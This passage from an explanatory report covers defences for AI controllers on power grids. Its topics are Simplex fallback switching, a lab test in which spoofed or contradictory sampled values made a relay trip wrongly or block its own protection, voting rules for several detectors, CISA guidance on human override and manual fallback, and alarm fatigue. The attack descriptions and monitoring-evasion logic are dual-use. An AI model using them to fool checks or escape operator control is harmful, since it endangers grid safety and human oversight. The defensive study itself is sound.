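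The controller can also estimate the size of the falsification and subtract it. *Detection-Triggered Recursive Impact Mitigation against Secondary False Data Injection Attacks in Microgrids* (2024) tests this in simulation on a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. An earlier method needed about 5 seconds of observation to estimate a constant error. After its correction, the generators shared the load properly again, but the voltage remained about 2 volts off. The new method made a similarly accurate estimate as soon as the alarm went off, and it also worked when the error kept changing. Both methods need an alarm first, so they can't correct a falsification that no check has detected.

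False readings also need to be removed from the records. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 880* (2019) tells operators to switch to another load forecast when telemetry is bad, and to make sure good data have overwritten the bad readings, which would otherwise affect later forecasts. The same precaution makes sense for any AI model that learns from recent measurements.

### Blocking an action and falling back

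Blocking an AI controller's action is safe only if something else can take over. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture for this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. A simpler controller is designed to keep the system safe, even if it performs less well. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's actions might become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that the simpler controller should be verifiable, which a learned model usually isn't.

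The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller still has time to act. Suppose the flow on a line is rising by 2 MW a minute, the check takes one minute to detect a problem, and conventional dispatch takes four more to stop the rise. The flow will grow by 10 MW in those five minutes, so the module's switching threshold has to be at least 10 MW below the limit. A slower check needs a larger margin, which means more unnecessary switches and less use of the AI controller.

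A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the controller it replaces. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says engineers must check whether the two share sensors, power supplies, processors, communication or timing. If the falsified P13 and P23 reach both the AI model and the conventional dispatch program, switching between them does not help. Falling back works well when the model is faulty, but it is a poor response to false readings unless the fallback uses other sensors or needs fewer of them.

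Some automatic responses can do more harm than the attack. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that decides whether to reboot a live industrial process after an alarm. The agent trained on 14 days of network traffic and reads six packet counts, which alone wouldn't show whether the equipment's condition made a reboot dangerous. On a grid, restarting a relay just as a fault occurs could leave the fault uncleared.

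### Relays that stopped protecting the line

A laboratory test with industrial relays provides the clearest evidence that a safety response can itself be dangerous. Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi (2026), in *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems*, connected two Siemens devices, one as a merging unit and the other as a protection relay. An amplifier produced the currents and voltages of a simulated line, and the relay sent its trip signal back to the amplifier. The researchers then tried four attacks.

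| Attack | What the relay did | Did the relay raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| False samples imitated a short circuit | Ordered a trip on a healthy line | No |
| Samples from normal operation hid a real fault | Nothing | No |
| A second stream contradicted the real one | Blocked its protection | Yes |
| The devices lost reliable time | Blocked its protection, and a real fault stayed on the line | Yes |

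In the third and fourth attacks, the relay detected that its data were unreliable and did not act on them, as it was designed to do. In the third, its log shows that the protection became inactive about 5 milliseconds after the first alarm. But an attacker who wants a fault to cause damage can disable such a relay's protection just by making its data look suspicious, without getting it to accept false data.

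The streams in this test had no authentication. With a MAC, the relay would have rejected false samples from an attacker without the key and could have kept using the real stream. But an attacker who altered the genuine frames in transit would still have left the relay without valid data, which causes it to block itself. Authentication can therefore turn a false trip into a loss of protection. That is usually the better outcome on a healthy line, but it becomes dangerous if a fault occurs before someone restores the data.

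The relay was a commercial product running in real time, so the results are strong evidence of how it behaves. But the test covered only one line and one relay, so it doesn't show how large an outage would follow. On a real grid, backup relays should eventually clear the fault, but those in neighbouring substations usually wait a few tenths of a second and disconnect more of the grid.

### Confirmation from a wire and from the far end

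Mishchenko and colleagues propose giving the relay two more sources of information. The first is a yes-or-no signal from the merging unit over a separate wire, which doesn't pass through the substation network. The second is a signal from the relay at the other end of the line, over the separate link that such relays often already have. The proposed rule amounts to

trip = M and (S or R)

where M means that the merging unit confirms a fault over the wire, S that the sampled values show one, and R that the far relay reports one.

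False samples alone then couldn't cause a trip, because the merging unit would measure a healthy line and M would be false. If an attacker hid a real fault or made the relay treat its samples as unreliable, M and R would both be true and the relay could still trip. Mishchenko and colleagues estimate that the wire adds less than a millisecond of delay and the link to the far relay adds a few milliseconds. They expect the cost to be low because many substations already have the needed connections, though the relay's firmware would need new logic.

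This scheme is only an outline and has not yet been tested. It treats the merging unit as trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against someone who controls that device or has tampered with the wiring to its sensors. Every trip also requires M, so one broken wire could stop the relay from clearing any fault. Requiring any two of the three signals would remove that weakness and still prevent a trip based on false samples alone. The far relay may not help much on a line that only supplies customers, because little current flows into a fault from that end.

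The merging unit also has to detect faults on its own, which a basic one can't do. SEL, a relay maker, already sells merging units with built-in protective functions, so this part of the proposal looks practical.

### How many checks should have to agree

A utility with several checks has to choose how many must fail before it responds. Suppose three independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent. The chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³ if one failed check is enough and 0.05³ if all three must fail. If at least two must fail, it is the same as the chance of a wrong majority vote among three models, worked out earlier. With the recall in place of the false-alarm rate, the same formulas give the chance of detecting an attack, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of missing it.

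| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% |

Requiring all three checks to fail almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly half the attacks. Requiring two looks like a good compromise, because it gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than a single check. All these figures assume the checks are independent, and checks that share data or training will do worse.

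The comparison is not quite fair, because engineers can adjust each check's threshold to suit the rule. The thresholds in the next table give every rule the same overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. As in the previous section, each check reads a number that follows a bell curve, and the attack shifts it by two standard deviations. The last column shows the results when the attack affects only one of the three numbers.

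| Rule | False-alarm rate of each check | Detected if all three are affected | Detected if only one is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1.7% | 84% | 47% |
| At least two of three | 13.5% | 91% | 21% |
| All three | 36.8% | 86% | 13% |

Requiring two checks to fail gives the best result when every check can detect the attack. If only one can, a rule that counts any single failure detects more than twice as many attacks as the next best rule. This can happen with the checks recommended in the previous section, because they use different kinds of evidence and an attack may leave traces in only one. A failed authentication tag, for example, should count by itself even if the physics check and every AI model find nothing wrong.

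The number of failed checks required can also depend on the response. One could be enough for recording the event and fetching another reading, since these have little downside. Blocking an AI model's dispatch proposal might require two, unless a single failed check shows that the proposal would break a limit.

### What official guidance asks for

The main government guidance on this subject is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers all critical infrastructure, not only power grids.

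CISA's guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the normal process for approving changes. If the AI changes the control logic itself, the guidance calls for points at which people can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

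Under the guidance, owners should have a way to return every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds for doing this, such as a minimum level of performance, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They should also log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of people and other machines.

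CISA leaves the thresholds to each owner, which is reasonable for guidance that covers dams and factories as well as grids. But human approval is too slow for protection, where decisions take milliseconds. CISA acknowledges that AI may not meet strict timing requirements. Together with its warning about safety decisions, this suggests leaving protection to relays with fixed rules. For automatic generation control, people can set limits in advance and review the results, but they can't approve a command every few seconds.

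### Alarms and the people who answer them

Operators can help when they have minutes to act and something independent to check. Under ERCOT's operating procedures (2025), if the grid has had too much generation for 10 consecutive minutes, staff call the companies responsible for the overproducing generators and issue an instruction. A similar call could establish whether a suspicious reading is true. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and against what they can see and hear.

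False alarms take up operators' time for such checks. The network-traffic detector in the previous section raises a false alarm in 2.4 per cent of two-minute windows, which would mean about six in an eight-hour shift. If each took 10 minutes to investigate, operators would spend an hour of every shift on them.

CISA also tells owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, because attacks are rare. The same detector would produce about 6,300 false alarms a year. If one 20-minute attack occurred that year and the detector flagged nine of the attack's ten windows, only about one alarm in 700 would be real. Operators would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the attack. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.02 per cent to produce only one false alarm a week.

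Waiting for a second alarm before calling an operator would reduce false calls. If false alarms in successive windows were independent, two in a row would occur about once every seven shifts. In practice they often cluster, because whatever caused the first one may still be there two minutes later. Waiting also delays the response. The same trade-off appeared in the wide-area control study, where averaging fewer than three detector scores did little to reduce false detections and averaging more than six could make detection late.

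People also need to know how to run the system without the AI. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose manual skills. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure is second-hand, from an industry coalition's report covering several sectors, so it may not describe power companies well. Still, it suggests that a utility should test its manual fallback before relying on it.

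### The cost of running several models

Three models need roughly three times the computing power of one similar model, but computing may not be the largest expense. CISA also lists extra hardware, software and security infrastructure, since every added component gives attackers another possible way in. It also notes that models become less accurate as the system they work on changes, so owners have to update and validate them regularly.

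That work grows faster than the number of models. Suppose each model changes four times a year and the utility repeats its tests for shared errors after each change. With three models, there are 12 changes a year, and each requires comparisons with the two other models, making 24 comparisons. With five models, there are 20 changes and 80 comparisons. Staff must also keep falsified readings out of each model's training data.

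The delay depends on the voting rule. If three models take 6, 8 and 16 seconds to answer, a majority can be ready after 8 seconds, but a unanimous decision always takes 16. Both delays are acceptable for dispatch every five minutes but far too slow for automatic generation control. If the slowest model stops responding, a majority vote can continue without it, while a system that requires unanimity has to fall back.

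Disagreements take up staff time too. In the earlier example, three models with an independent error rate of 5 per cent failed to agree unanimously in 14 per cent of cases. With dispatch every five minutes, about 41 of the 288 decisions each day would have to be made another way. An operator who spent five minutes on each would need nearly three and a half hours a day, and some decisions would be late. A utility could avoid most of this by using the conventional dispatch program whenever the models disagree and asking an operator only if that program's result also fails a check.
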